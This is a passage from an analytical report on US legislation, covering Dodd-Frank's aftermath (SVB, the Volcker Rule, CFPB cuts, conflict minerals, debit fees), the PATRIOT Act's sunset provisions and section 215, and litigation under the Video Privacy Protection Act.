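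The Fed's own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had identified serious problems but acted too slowly, and that the looser rules of 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made matters worse. The review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have had to meet a full liquidity requirement, and would have fallen about 9 percent short of it in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Under the 2019 rules, its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

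Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes at the Fed, rejected the review's conclusion about them. Frank, by then a director of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, also denied that the higher threshold was to blame. There are good reasons to doubt parts of Barr's case. Silicon Valley Bank could have met the liquidity requirement by holding more Treasury bonds, which were losing value too. Its customers tried to withdraw far more in two days than the requirement is designed to cover in a month. The Fed's main stress scenarios in 2022 and 2023 had interest rates falling, so they would not have tested for the risk that caused the bank to fail. Supervisors already had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times the average for its peers, and did not press it to fix them.

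The strongest argument for Barr's view is that, under the $50 billion threshold, the bank would have entered the stricter regime around 2018, when it was a quarter of its final size, and would have had years to build better risk controls. Whether it would have done so is uncertain. The 2018 act made lighter treatment possible, but the Fed chose much of that treatment itself, so the evidence better supports the view that the combined changes contributed to the bank's failure than the view that the statute alone was to blame.

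### The Volcker rule

Section 619, known as the Volcker Rule after Paul Volcker, bars banks from trading most securities and derivatives for their own profit and from owning or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds. The statute exempts market-making, in which a bank buys and sells to serve customers, and hedging against the bank's own risks. Both can look identical to forbidden trading, since a bank that buys a bond may be planning to sell it to a customer or betting that its price will rise. Congress left five agencies to define the difference. They missed their October 2011 deadline and in December 2013 adopted a rule that ran to more than 900 pages with its explanation.

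Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service argued that proprietary trading had nothing to do with the crisis. Supporters of the Volcker Rule answered that banks with a public safety net should not add speculation to the risks of lending. Research on the rule's effects only partly supports them. In *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, Keppo and Korte (2018) found that the most affected banks shrank their trading books after the announcement but did not become less risky overall. *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2018) compared how dealers covered by the rule and other dealers handled corporate bonds that had just lost their investment-grade rating, when sellers most need buyers. The covered dealers provided less liquidity than before, and the others did not fully make up the difference. The drafters had tried to prevent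 this by exempting market-making.

The ban is still in force but is narrower. The 2018 act exempted most banks with assets of $10 billion or less. In 2019 the agencies dropped a presumption that any position held for under 60 days was proprietary trading, and in 2020 they let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including some venture capital funds. They could do most of this without Congress because they had written the definitions.

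### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has kept its statutory powers but lost much of its capacity to use them. Dodd-Frank gave it authority that seven agencies had shared over mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer finance. To protect it from political pressure, Congress put the bureau under a single director whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The director could also draw money from the Fed without an annual vote in Congress, up to 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs.

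Opponents challenged both protections in the Supreme Court. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court voted five to four to strike down the limit on dismissal but left the agency in place, as it had with the PCAOB. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), it voted seven to two to uphold the funding arrangement.

The arrangement offered less protection against a hostile Congress and president acting together. In 2025 the House voted to cut the cap to $249 million. Senate Republicans first proposed zero, which the Senate parliamentarian rejected, and then settled on 6.5 percent of the Fed's 2009 expenses, according to Orrick's *Congress reduces CFPB's budget request cap following passage of reconciliation bill* (2025). The cut became law that July in a large budget act and lowered the year's cap from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's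 *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025). The bureau had requested $729 million the year before.

By then the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new leaders had halted most of its work. In February 2025 acting director Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, ordered staff to stop working. The orders paused 274 examinations of financial firms and 80 investigations, according to *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026), a review by the inspector general for the Fed and the bureau. On 17 April the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of its roughly 1,600 employees, and a federal judge suspended them the next day. In March 2026 the bureau proposed a smaller cut of 618 jobs. In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its staff union that put layoffs on hold until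 the Senate confirms a director or until 4 January 2027, whichever comes first, according to *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026).

Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve to keep its own appropriations committees at a distance, but it apparently did not plan for a director who would refuse to request the money. The Fed's interest costs had exceeded its income since 2022, and in November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the Fed therefore had no "combined earnings" from which to pay the bureau. Vought declined to request any funds. Three federal district judges rejected the department's reading, most recently in September 2026, holding that "earnings" means revenue before expenses, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. By then,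 Vought had requested money under a court order.

The bureau still operates, on a much smaller scale. It completed 200 examinations in 2024 and planned 64 for 2026. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it started one public enforcement action and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory*. Its leaders describe this as a return to cases with identifiable victims and clear legal authority. Although the courts had stopped the mass layoffs, nearly 30 percent of the staff employed in September 2024 had left, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says*.

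In September 2026 the Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as CFPB director on a party-line vote (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Covington's *What's Next for CFPB After Big Beautiful Funding Cuts* (2025) suggests that a later Democratic Congress and president could restore the bureau's old funding cap through another budget bill, though it would take a year or two to hire and train enough people to spend the money. Meanwhile, private lawyers are preparing to bring cases the bureau has abandoned, according to Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026).

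### Conflict minerals

Section 1502, which covers conflict minerals, had nothing to do with the financial crisis. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo made money by taxing or controlling mines, and advocacy groups such as the Enough Project wanted Western companies to stop buying minerals from those mines. Senator Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, had introduced a bill on the subject in 2009 with two Democrats. In May 2010 he offered a version as an amendment to the financial reform bill. The Senate accepted the amendment without a recorded vote, though Brownback later voted against the whole act.

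Dodd-Frank's section on conflict minerals covers companies that report to the SEC and need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to make their products. They must investigate each year whether the minerals came from Congo or its neighbours and, if so, describe what they did to trace them. The section does not ban any purchases. The SEC adopted the detailed rule in August 2012 by three votes to two, more than a year late, after industry groups had predicted compliance costs of $9 billion to $16 billion. About 1,300 companies filed the first reports in 2014. GAO estimated from a sample that 67 percent of them could not determine which country their minerals came from.

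Buyers had reacted long before those reports. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. When the ban ended, many smelters refused minerals without conflict-free certification. Congo had almost no certification system, so this was close to a boycott. Tens of thousands of people who dug ore by hand lost income. Gold largely escaped the boycott because valuable amounts are easy to smuggle.

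In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim compared conflict before and after the ban and the boycott in territories of eastern Congo with many of the targeted mines and in other territories there. Looting of civilians increased, and battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. They argue that a militia that taxes a mine has a reason to protect the people who work there, and loses that reason when the mine stops paying. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) covered a longer period, from 2004 to 2015. It estimated that, in a territory with an average number of gold mines, the act raised the incidence of battles by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent, relative to earlier averages.

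In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the targeted mines with those in villages elsewhere, before and after the boycott began, using a household survey in which mothers reported births and deaths. Infant deaths near the mines rose by at least 143 percent, from a baseline of about 60 per 1,000 births to about 146. There were signs that mothers could afford less health care. The survey covered few villages close to mines, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

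The Enough Project and other supporters replied that the critics had blamed an American law for a Congolese president's mining ban and for disruption during a transition. They cited surveys by IPIS, a Belgian research institute, in which about four in five tin, tantalum and tungsten miners worked at sites free of armed groups by 2016. The replies have some merit, because the studies cannot cleanly separate the effects of the ban from those of the boycott, and a major rebellion began in the region in 2012. But the mine surveys do not contradict the violence studies, because militias that leave a tin mine may go to a gold mine or a village. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no empirical evidence that the SEC's rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that the rule was associated with the spread of violence around small gold mines.

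Section 1502 remains law but is enforced less strictly. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that requiring companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the report.

### Debit card fees

Senator Richard Durbin's amendment, section 1075, was also added on the Senate floor. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop pays a fee to the customer's bank. The Durbin amendment required the Fed to keep that fee "reasonable and proportional" to the bank's cost and exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets. In 2011 the Fed capped the fee, which had averaged about 44 cents, at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, with an extra cent for fraud prevention.

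Supporters expected shops to pass the savings to customers. Because the cap depends on a bank's size, researchers can compare banks above and below the threshold. Mukharlyamov and Sarin did so in *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* and found that the large banks recovered much of their lost revenue by charging more for current accounts. They found little evidence of broad savings for shoppers. In a survey by Wang, Schwartz and Mitchell (2014), hardly any merchants said they had cut prices. Some small shops paid more than before, because card networks withdrew discounts on small purchases once the cap cut revenue from larger ones.

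Retailers have argued that the Fed set the cap too high. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota agreed that the Fed had counted costs the statute excludes. The judge struck down the rule but left it in effect during the appeal.

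## The USA PATRIOT Act, a broad law with expiry dates on some of its parts

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Act widened the federal government's powers to investigate terrorism and other crimes. It is an omnibus law, with ten titles covering subjects including surveillance, money laundering, border control, aid to victims and criminal law. Congress put an expiry date on sixteen of the surveillance provisions and left the others permanent. The Act is useful for studying what a sunset clause changes, because both kinds of provision passed in the same vote after the same crisis.

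### Old proposals in a new bill

The Justice Department sent Congress a draft about a week after the attacks. Several of the powers that became law had been proposed before and failed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, President Clinton asked for wider use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to the next, but Congress refused in 1996. A methamphetamine bill of 1999 would have let agents search a building and tell the owner later. Congress dropped that clause after civil liberties groups and some conservative Republicans objected, and passed the rest in 2000. The act's banking title drew on a money-laundering bill that a House committee approved in 2000 but Phil Gramm, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, blocked.

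The House Judiciary Committee voted 36 to 0 for a version in which the surveillance powers expired after two years. The Senate's bill had no expiry date. Negotiators settled on an expiry date of 31 December 2005, and the final text passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

Sunset clauses are commonly used to help a controversial bill pass by assuring critics that it will not be permanent (Westminster Foundation for Democracy, 2022). Romano gives a similar explanation for why the PATRIOT Act had a sunset clause and Sarbanes-Oxley, passed nine months later, did not. Enough members of both parties were uneasy about the PATRIOT Act's new police powers that party discipline could not guarantee its passage. The bill also came from the administration, so no legislator's name was on it and none had a legacy to protect.

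### What happened to the sixteen provisions

The temporary provisions included powers to seize voicemail with an ordinary warrant, to intercept the communications of computer intruders and to obtain electronic evidence anywhere in the country with one warrant, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. Two other temporary provisions, Sections 206 and 215, became far more contentious. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps in foreign intelligence cases. Section 215 let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order any business to hand over records or other "tangible things". The temporary powers would continue after the expiry date for intelligence investigations that had begun before it and for crimes committed before it, according to *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (Doyle, 2005).

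Congress missed the first deadline. In December 2005 a bipartisan group of senators blocked the renewal bill because they wanted more safeguards, and Congress postponed the expiry to 3 February and then to 10 March 2006 (Doyle, 2006, *USA Patriot Act Sunset*). The act that passed made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent and gave sections 206 and 215 a new expiry date, which Congress later extended repeatedly.

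| When Congress acted | New expiry date for section 215 | How |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 31 December 2005 | The PATRIOT Act |
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | Stopgap |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | Stopgap |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Renewal act, with new safeguards |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | Rider on a defence spending bill |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | Renewal without changes |
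| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | Stopgap |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | Renewal without changes |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | The USA FREEDOM Act, after a lapse of about a day |
| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | Rider on a stopgap spending bill |

### The telephone records programme

The government came to use section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, a use that the debates of 2001 had not covered. The National Security Agency (NSA) had begun this collection in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006, eleven weeks after the renewal act, the surveillance court agreed that section 215 could authorise it. Certain telephone companies then had to deliver nearly all their call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

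Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a review by an independent agency that Congress had set up on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, explains how the NSA used the database. An analyst started from one number, called the seed, after one of 22 designated officials had found a reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others, these three steps could have reached a million numbers. The NSA kept the records for five years.

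The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when the Guardian published documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In January 2014 the board reported that the programme had shown "minimal value" against terrorism. Its members had received classified briefings but could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise it mostly supplied leads that duplicated the FBI's own work, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

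The board agreed that ruling out an American connection saves investigators time, but doubted that this justified collecting everyone's call records. The government had every reason to show the board its best cases, and those cases were weak. That counts against the program even if, as a defender could argue, seven years is a short trial for a tool meant to stop rare attacks.

The board also concluded that the programme was unlawful, for four reasons. The records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them. If every call in the country was "relevant" to an investigation, the word would have no limit. The companies had to keep supplying new records instead of handing over existing ones. Section 215 gave its power to the FBI and did not mention the NSA. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of this analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations, including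 the one to end the programme.

A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about section 215 in May 2015, less than a month before the next expiry date. Senate leaders wanted to renew the section unchanged, but opponents of the programme only had to wait for it to expire. The section lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215 and left the records with the telephone companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later noted that the government could still get a court order for records on a particular target, including daily deliveries and a second set of records based on the first. The act also let the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers, as the board had recommended.

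The NSA shut down the narrower programme in 2019, after it had cost about $100 million over four years and produced two leads that the FBI did not already have. In March 2020 the House voted to renew section 215 without the call records programme. The Senate passed an amended version in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders gave up on passing it. Section 215 and the roving wiretap power had lapsed on 15 March, and Congress has not revived them.

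### Delayed-notice searches, which had no expiry date

Section 213 revived the clause that Congress had dropped from the methamphetamine bill. Police normally tell people when searching their property. Under section 213, a judge can let agents enter, look around and give notice later if immediate notice might, for example, endanger someone or lead a suspect to destroy evidence. Some federal appeals courts had already approved such searches, and section 213 authorized them nationwide for any federal crime.

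U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* records 16,987 requests for these warrants in the year to September 2023. Judges refused 73 of them, along with 4 of 9,328 requests to extend the delay. Drug offences accounted for 72 percent of the warrants, fraud for 6 percent and weapons offences for 5 percent. Terrorism was not among the three most common categories, so its share can hardly have been more than 5 percent. Drugs made up a similar share, between 70 and 72 percent, in both fiscal 2019, when U.S. Courts counted 18,106 requests, and fiscal 2021, when its *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2021* recorded 19,666.

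The wording covers any crime, so this use of the power is not misuse. The Justice Department had wanted the power for drug cases before the attacks, and Congress had recently refused it. Unusually, the department then gained this tool for ordinary policing through a law that its sponsors presented as a defence against terrorism. The low number of judges' refusals is hard to interpret, since prosecutors may bring only strong requests or judges may not examine them closely.

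In July 2003 the House voted 309 to 118 for a spending-bill rider that would have cut off money for delayed-notice searches under section 213, but the rider never became law. Because section 213 was permanent, even a House majority that large could not undo it on its own. Section 215 had an expiry date, so in 2015 a minority of senators could make it lapse by withholding consent to an extension.

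Section 213 had no expiry date, but Congress still changed it during the review of 2005 and 2006. The original text allowed notice of a search to be delayed for any "reasonable period". The renewal act normally limits the first delay to 30 days and each extension to 90, though judges may allow longer if the facts justify it. It also created the annual count of delayed-notice warrants, which began in fiscal 2007 according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report*. Other sections were due to expire, so Congress had to pass a renewal bill, and critics used that bill to get changes to section 213 as well.

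The banking title had a third arrangement, under which it would continue unless Congress acted. From October 2004, Congress could end the whole title by passing a joint resolution under a fast-track procedure. It repealed this option that December without having used it, and banks still have to verify their customers' identities under rules based on the title.

### The case for sunset clauses

Romano has argued for years that financial laws written in a crisis, and the agency rules based on them, should expire unless Congress renews them. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021), Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin restate the argument with a comparison from biology. Legislators who act just after a crisis know little about its causes. Their laws are hard to change later, while the markets they regulate keep changing. Some provisions will therefore prove unsuitable or have unforeseeable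 effects. Romano and Levin liken periodic renewal to evolution, in which mutation and recombination rework what already exists, and expect legislators to revise laws more often than discard them.

Romano recommends that a law with an expiry date also state, when it is first passed, how it will be judged. For Dodd-Frank, the tests might be whether banks had become more stable and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. Independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president, would collect the evidence and recommend repeal, revision or renewal. If the responsible committees ignored the recommendation, the full House and Senate would vote on it. Romano expects that, without these additions, legislators whose attention has moved elsewhere will renew laws as a formality. Many American states adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the 1970s, and several gave them up because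 part-time legislators lacked the time and staff to do them properly.

The law professor John Coffee objects that such reviews would favour industry, because public attention would have faded by the time a law came up for renewal. Romano answers that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby even when public attention is low, and that a public hearing is harder to capture than an agency's rulemaking. McDonnell agrees that a public review is useful but thinks it "foolhardy" to expect Congress to renew strict rules during a boom. He would require the expert study and let the law continue by default.

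Critics also argue that temporary laws make planning hard and give interest groups a reason to lobby again at every deadline. Romano answers the planning objection by pointing to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Congress created with an expiry date and has kept renewing, while the derivatives industry still innovated rapidly. That reply is persuasive for products that firms can design within a few years, but less so for investments that take a decade to pay off. Sponsors have since proposed expiry dates for AI laws too.

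### How the PATRIOT Act's record bears on it

The record supports the claim that a deadline forces legislators to reconsider a law. Congress tightened several powers in 2006 because it had to pass something, and in 2015 the approaching expiry gave opponents of bulk collection leverage. Sections 206 and 215 are the only two of the sixteen provisions with expiry dates that eventually lapsed, while the permanent surveillance powers mostly remain. This evidence is limited, however, because Congress applied the sunset clause to the provisions that worried it most, which would have attracted more scrutiny anyway.

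Renewal votes on section 215 did little good when legislators lacked the facts. In 2006 Congress debated the section in public without any public mention of bulk collection. In *Statement of David Medine*, his testimony as the oversight board's chairman, Medine (2014) said the government should have disclosed during that renewal that it meant to rely on the section for bulk collection. Congress then renewed the section unchanged for one year in 2010 and for four years in 2011, with two stopgap extensions. Some members had access to classified summaries but could not discuss them openly, and almost nobody who voted could tell whether the programme was failing. The programme's defenders later argued that Congress must have approved it, since Congress had extended section 215 while the programme was running. The oversight board rejected this reasoning.

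Romano's design would have helped here, since the PATRIOT Act's sunset clause contained a date but no criteria or expert panel. The oversight board later did much of what such a panel would do. It had access to classified material and judged the programme by its results. But Medine, its only full-time member, took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the first Snowden story and after every routine renewal. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunset laws in the American states work best if the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is a deliberate choice, but from 2009 to 2011 few people in Congress expected section 215 to expire.

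The expiry dates also encouraged brinkmanship. Congress extended section 215 twice through riders on must-pass spending bills. In May 2011 President Obama, who was in France, had an autopen sign the renewal minutes before the powers expired.

In the 1980s Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, saw a danger that sunset clauses could end programmes most legislators support, because a minority can block the vote to renew them. The lapse of 2020 illustrates this. Both chambers had passed bills to keep section 215, and the oversight board had criticised its use for bulk collection, not ordinary requests for one suspect's records. Yet the whole section expired, along with roving wiretaps in intelligence cases. Romano responds to Breyer by proposing to limit debate on renewals, as the Senate does for budget bills, but that would not have stopped a presidential veto.

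The powers partly survived expiry. An exception for earlier investigations let the FBI keep using section 215 in cases opened before March 2020. For new cases, the law reverted to its narrower 1998 form, which covered only the records of transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car-rental firms. In 2025, the Department of Justice still had to report its applications for business records.

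## The Video Privacy Protection Act, a narrow law that outlived its technology

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 forbids businesses that rent, sell or deliver videos from disclosing what a customer has watched, unless the customer consents or another exception applies. This targeted law takes up little more than a page of the U.S. Code and has no expiry date. Congress wrote it for shops that rented out video cassettes. Few of those shops are left, but lawyers now often use the Act against websites, and the National Law Review's *2026 Year in Review* ranks it among the most actively litigated privacy statutes in the country.

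### From Bork's rentals to a statute

In September 1987 the Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings on President Reagan's nomination of Robert Bork, a federal appeals judge, to the Supreme Court. Privacy was a central subject because Bork believed that people have only the privacy rights that specific laws give them. During the hearings, a video shop employee gave a Washington City Paper reporter a list of 146 films that Bork's family had rented. The resulting article revealed nothing embarrassing. According to Mondaq's *Defining "Consumer" In The Digital Age*, Bork liked Hitchcock films, spy thrillers and British costume dramas.

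Senators from both parties denounced the disclosure anyway. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988) quotes Alan Simpson, a Republican, as saying the article seemed "more real than anything I know about the right to privacy". A House member introduced the first bill on 21 October, less than four weeks after the article appeared. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Senate's version in May 1988. The Senate passed it on 14 October without objection, the House followed by voice vote, and Reagan signed it on 5 November.

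Since 1970, Congress had protected personal records one type at a time, with laws covering credit reports, student files, tax returns and bank records. A 1984 act barred cable companies from disclosing a subscriber's viewing habits without consent, and the 1988 Act largely extended that rule to video shops.

### What the Act says

The Act depends on three definitions, unchanged since 1988, in the U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records*. A "video tape service provider" is anyone whose business is renting, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The Senate committee's examples of similar materials were laser disks, open-reel films and CDI, an early interactive disc. A "consumer" is any "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from such a provider. "Personally identifiable information" includes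 information that "identifies a person as having requested or obtained specific video materials or services". A shop may therefore tell the police that a customer visited on a particular day, but not which film the customer rented or bought.

A provider is liable only if it knowingly discloses such information. It may disclose the information with the customer's written consent, in response to a warrant or certain court orders, or for debt collection, order fulfilment, request processing or a transfer of ownership. It may also sell mailing lists of customers who have had a chance to opt out.

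Anyone harmed by an unlawful disclosure can sue in federal court within two years. The court may award actual damages, with a minimum of $2,500, as well as punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Congress authorized no agency to write rules or grant exemptions, so the courts decide how far the Act extends, as they did with the Sarbanes-Oxley obstruction crimes. The Act overrides only state laws that require a disclosure it forbids, so states may protect viewers more strictly.

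Two of these choices came from experience with the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' files. That act allowed disclosure for "routine uses", and agencies and courts read the phrase so broadly that it weakened the rest of the act. The 1988 drafters therefore listed the permitted business tasks one by one. The committee also wanted fixed damages, which it said the 1974 act lacked. Someone whose rentals become public can rarely prove a financial loss, but the $2,500 minimum makes a lawsuit worthwhile.

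### The records Congress left out

The sponsors' original bill covered library loans as well as videos. The FBI wanted an exemption that would let it obtain library records with a letter from its director or his designee instead of a court order. On 4 October 1988 a House subcommittee refused, and its chairman said he would not take the bill further. The Senate committee, expecting the same amendment the next day, removed the library section, according to College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline*. In its own report, the committee said only that it could not resolve how the section would apply to law enforcement.

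The sponsors knew the Act left a great deal uncovered. In the Congressional Record's *Personal Privacy with Respect to Videotapes, Audiovisual Materials, and Library Materials* (1988), Senator Paul Simon says that computers keep records of where people travel and what they eat, buy, watch and read. Senator Charles Grassley says the bill defines privacy "in a narrow area". A federal commission had recommended in 1977 that Congress protect medical, insurance and employment records, among others, but the committee's 1988 list of privacy statutes includes none for those three. Film rentals gained a federal protection that most private medical files did not yet have because a reporter had obtained Bork's rental records.

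### From rental counters to tracking code

Few people sued under the Act in its first two decades, probably because a shop had little to gain from telling outsiders what its customers rented. Streaming gave companies more reason to share viewing records. The original text required consent "at the time the disclosure is sought", which made it hard for a service to post a subscriber's viewing on social media automatically. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, connects the January 2013 amendment with Netflix and the rise of streaming. The amendment lets people consent online and in advance, for up to two years, if the request is separate from other terms and they can withdraw. Congress left the three definitions alone, so the law still refers to cassettes.

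The current wave of class actions is about five years old, judging by ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA "Consumers"* (2026). Most of the suits concern tracking code such as the Meta Pixel, which website owners add to their pages to measure and target advertising. When a visitor opens a page with a video, the code can send Meta the page's address or the video's title, along with an identifier such as the visitor's Facebook ID. Plaintiffs argue that the website is a "video tape service provider" and has told Meta what they watched. Lawyers also bring mass arbitrations, in which thousands of people file individual claims at about the same time.

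Courts have generally agreed that the Act covers online video, even if video is not a company's main business. Defendants in 2026 included news publishers, sports leagues, fitness companies and online shops.

Suppose a sports site has a free newsletter with one million subscribers, all of whom watched a clip on the site while logged in to Facebook. If each recovered the $2,500 minimum, the site would owe $2.5 billion, before any punitive damages or lawyers' fees. If only one in a hundred claimed, it would still owe $25 million. A $2.5 billion judgment is unlikely, since the statute says a court "may" award damages and many cases end in dismissal or settlement, but a company deciding whether to settle has to consider the possibility. Inflation has cut the value of $2,500 by more than half since 1988, yet total potential liability has grown greatly because tracking code can disclose a million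 people's viewing as easily as one person's.

The drafters anticipated the general danger, though they could not have pictured this practice. Senator Patrick Leahy warned in 1987 that linked computers would make it easy to build a profile of someone from shopping, television and telephone records. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Congress that companies wanted personal information for advertising. But nobody seems to have foreseen that ordinary businesses would deliver video. The Act has no minimum company size and no requirement that video be central to the business. Such limits were hardly necessary in 1988, because few companies outside the video trade supplied films.

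Definitions that depend on a technology can change in effect without any change in wording, as may also happen to computing thresholds in AI bills. The words "similar audio visual materials" kept the Act from becoming obsolete when cassettes disappeared, but they also brought newspapers and retailers under a damages rule meant for video shops. The Act is still limited to video, so a news site may be liable under it for telling Meta which clip a reader watched, but not which article the person read.

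### When tracking data identify a viewer

Appeals courts disagree about whether tracking data are "personally identifiable information". In 2016 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, heard a case about a news app that had sent video titles, the phone's location and a device identifier to an analytics company. It held that the Act covers information "reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal" what someone watched, taking into account what the recipient could work out. The Third and Ninth Circuits instead ask whether an ordinary person could identify the viewer from the data.

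The Second Circuit, which includes New York, applied the ordinary-person test to Meta's code in 2025. It held that an ordinary person would not recognise a video title or an unlabelled Facebook ID in raw code, and it reasoned that a provider's liability should not depend on the recipient's sophistication. Under this test, a website does not have to guess what each recipient can decode. But the test can also exclude data that Meta could match to a Facebook account almost instantly, because a human reader could not. That seems hard to reconcile with a law about telling others what someone watched.

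The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court To Define 'Consumer' Under The VPPA*. Plaintiffs can also lose in the First Circuit, which upheld the dismissal of a suit over a Hearst news app that shared data with Google in November 2026, as Manganis (2026) reports in *Hearst App Doesn't Violate Video Privacy Law, 1st Circ. Says*.

### The Salazar cases

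Michael Salazar, a Californian, brought two similar suits in 2022. He had subscribed to free newsletters from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and from 247Sports, Paramount's college sports site, and had watched videos on their websites. He alleged that both had shared his viewing history with Meta.

In October 2024 the Second Circuit revived the NBA case, holding that a person can become a consumer by subscribing to any of a video provider's goods or services. The court found it enough that Salazar had given personal information in exchange for the newsletter, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court to Define "Consumer" Under VPPA* (2026). The Seventh Circuit later took the same view.

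The Sixth Circuit rejected the Paramount suit by two votes to one in April 2025, and the D.C. Circuit has since sided with the Sixth. Reading the statute as a whole, the majority took "goods or services" to mean audiovisual ones. Otherwise, it reasoned, someone who bought a hammer or a Scooby Doo coffee mug from a video seller would become a consumer, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Takes Up VPPA Case With Major Implications For Digital Advertising* recounts. The videos on 247Sports also appeared to be open to everyone, so Salazar's subscription had not given him access to them. Judge Rachel Bloomekatz dissented, arguing that buying or subscribing to anything from a company that offers video is enough to make someone a consumer, according to *Court Sides With Paramount In Video Privacy Battle* (Davis, 2025).

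The hammer example damages Salazar's argument less than it seems to, because even on his reading the buyer could sue only if the shop disclosed which videos he or she had obtained. In 1988 the Senate committee used the similar example of a department store that also sells video tapes, and said the store would have to protect only the video purchases. The committee based this limit on the definition of personal information, not on the word "consumer", which slightly favours Salazar. But it was thinking of a shopper who had bought the tape, and Salazar had neither bought nor subscribed to any video.

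The Supreme Court agreed on 26 January 2026 to hear *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, heard argument on 14 October, and had not ruled by early December. According to Boston 25 News' *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, Justice Elena Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could get consent or stop selling people's private information. Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked why the Act would not cover a restaurant chain such as Chick-fil-A. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Poised To Shape The Video Privacy Protection Act* (2026) reports that Salazar's lawyer appeared to concede that it would not, but that Kavanaugh doubted future plaintiffs would agree.

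Ford expected Salazar to win, perhaps with limits on later suits. Grande (2026), in *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law*, thought several justices were reluctant to extend the Act that far. A ruling for Paramount would largely limit these suits to companies such as Netflix that people subscribe to for video. If Salazar won, plaintiffs would still have to show that the tracking data identified them.

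### Why the Act lasted, and the gap around it

The Act may have survived because it threatened few interests, and the record of its passage supports this explanation. Leahy told the Senate that he had worked on the text with the video trade, direct marketers, the ACLU, librarians, the FBI and the Justice Department. The final Act let direct marketers keep their mailing lists and left out the library section, which the FBI had resisted.

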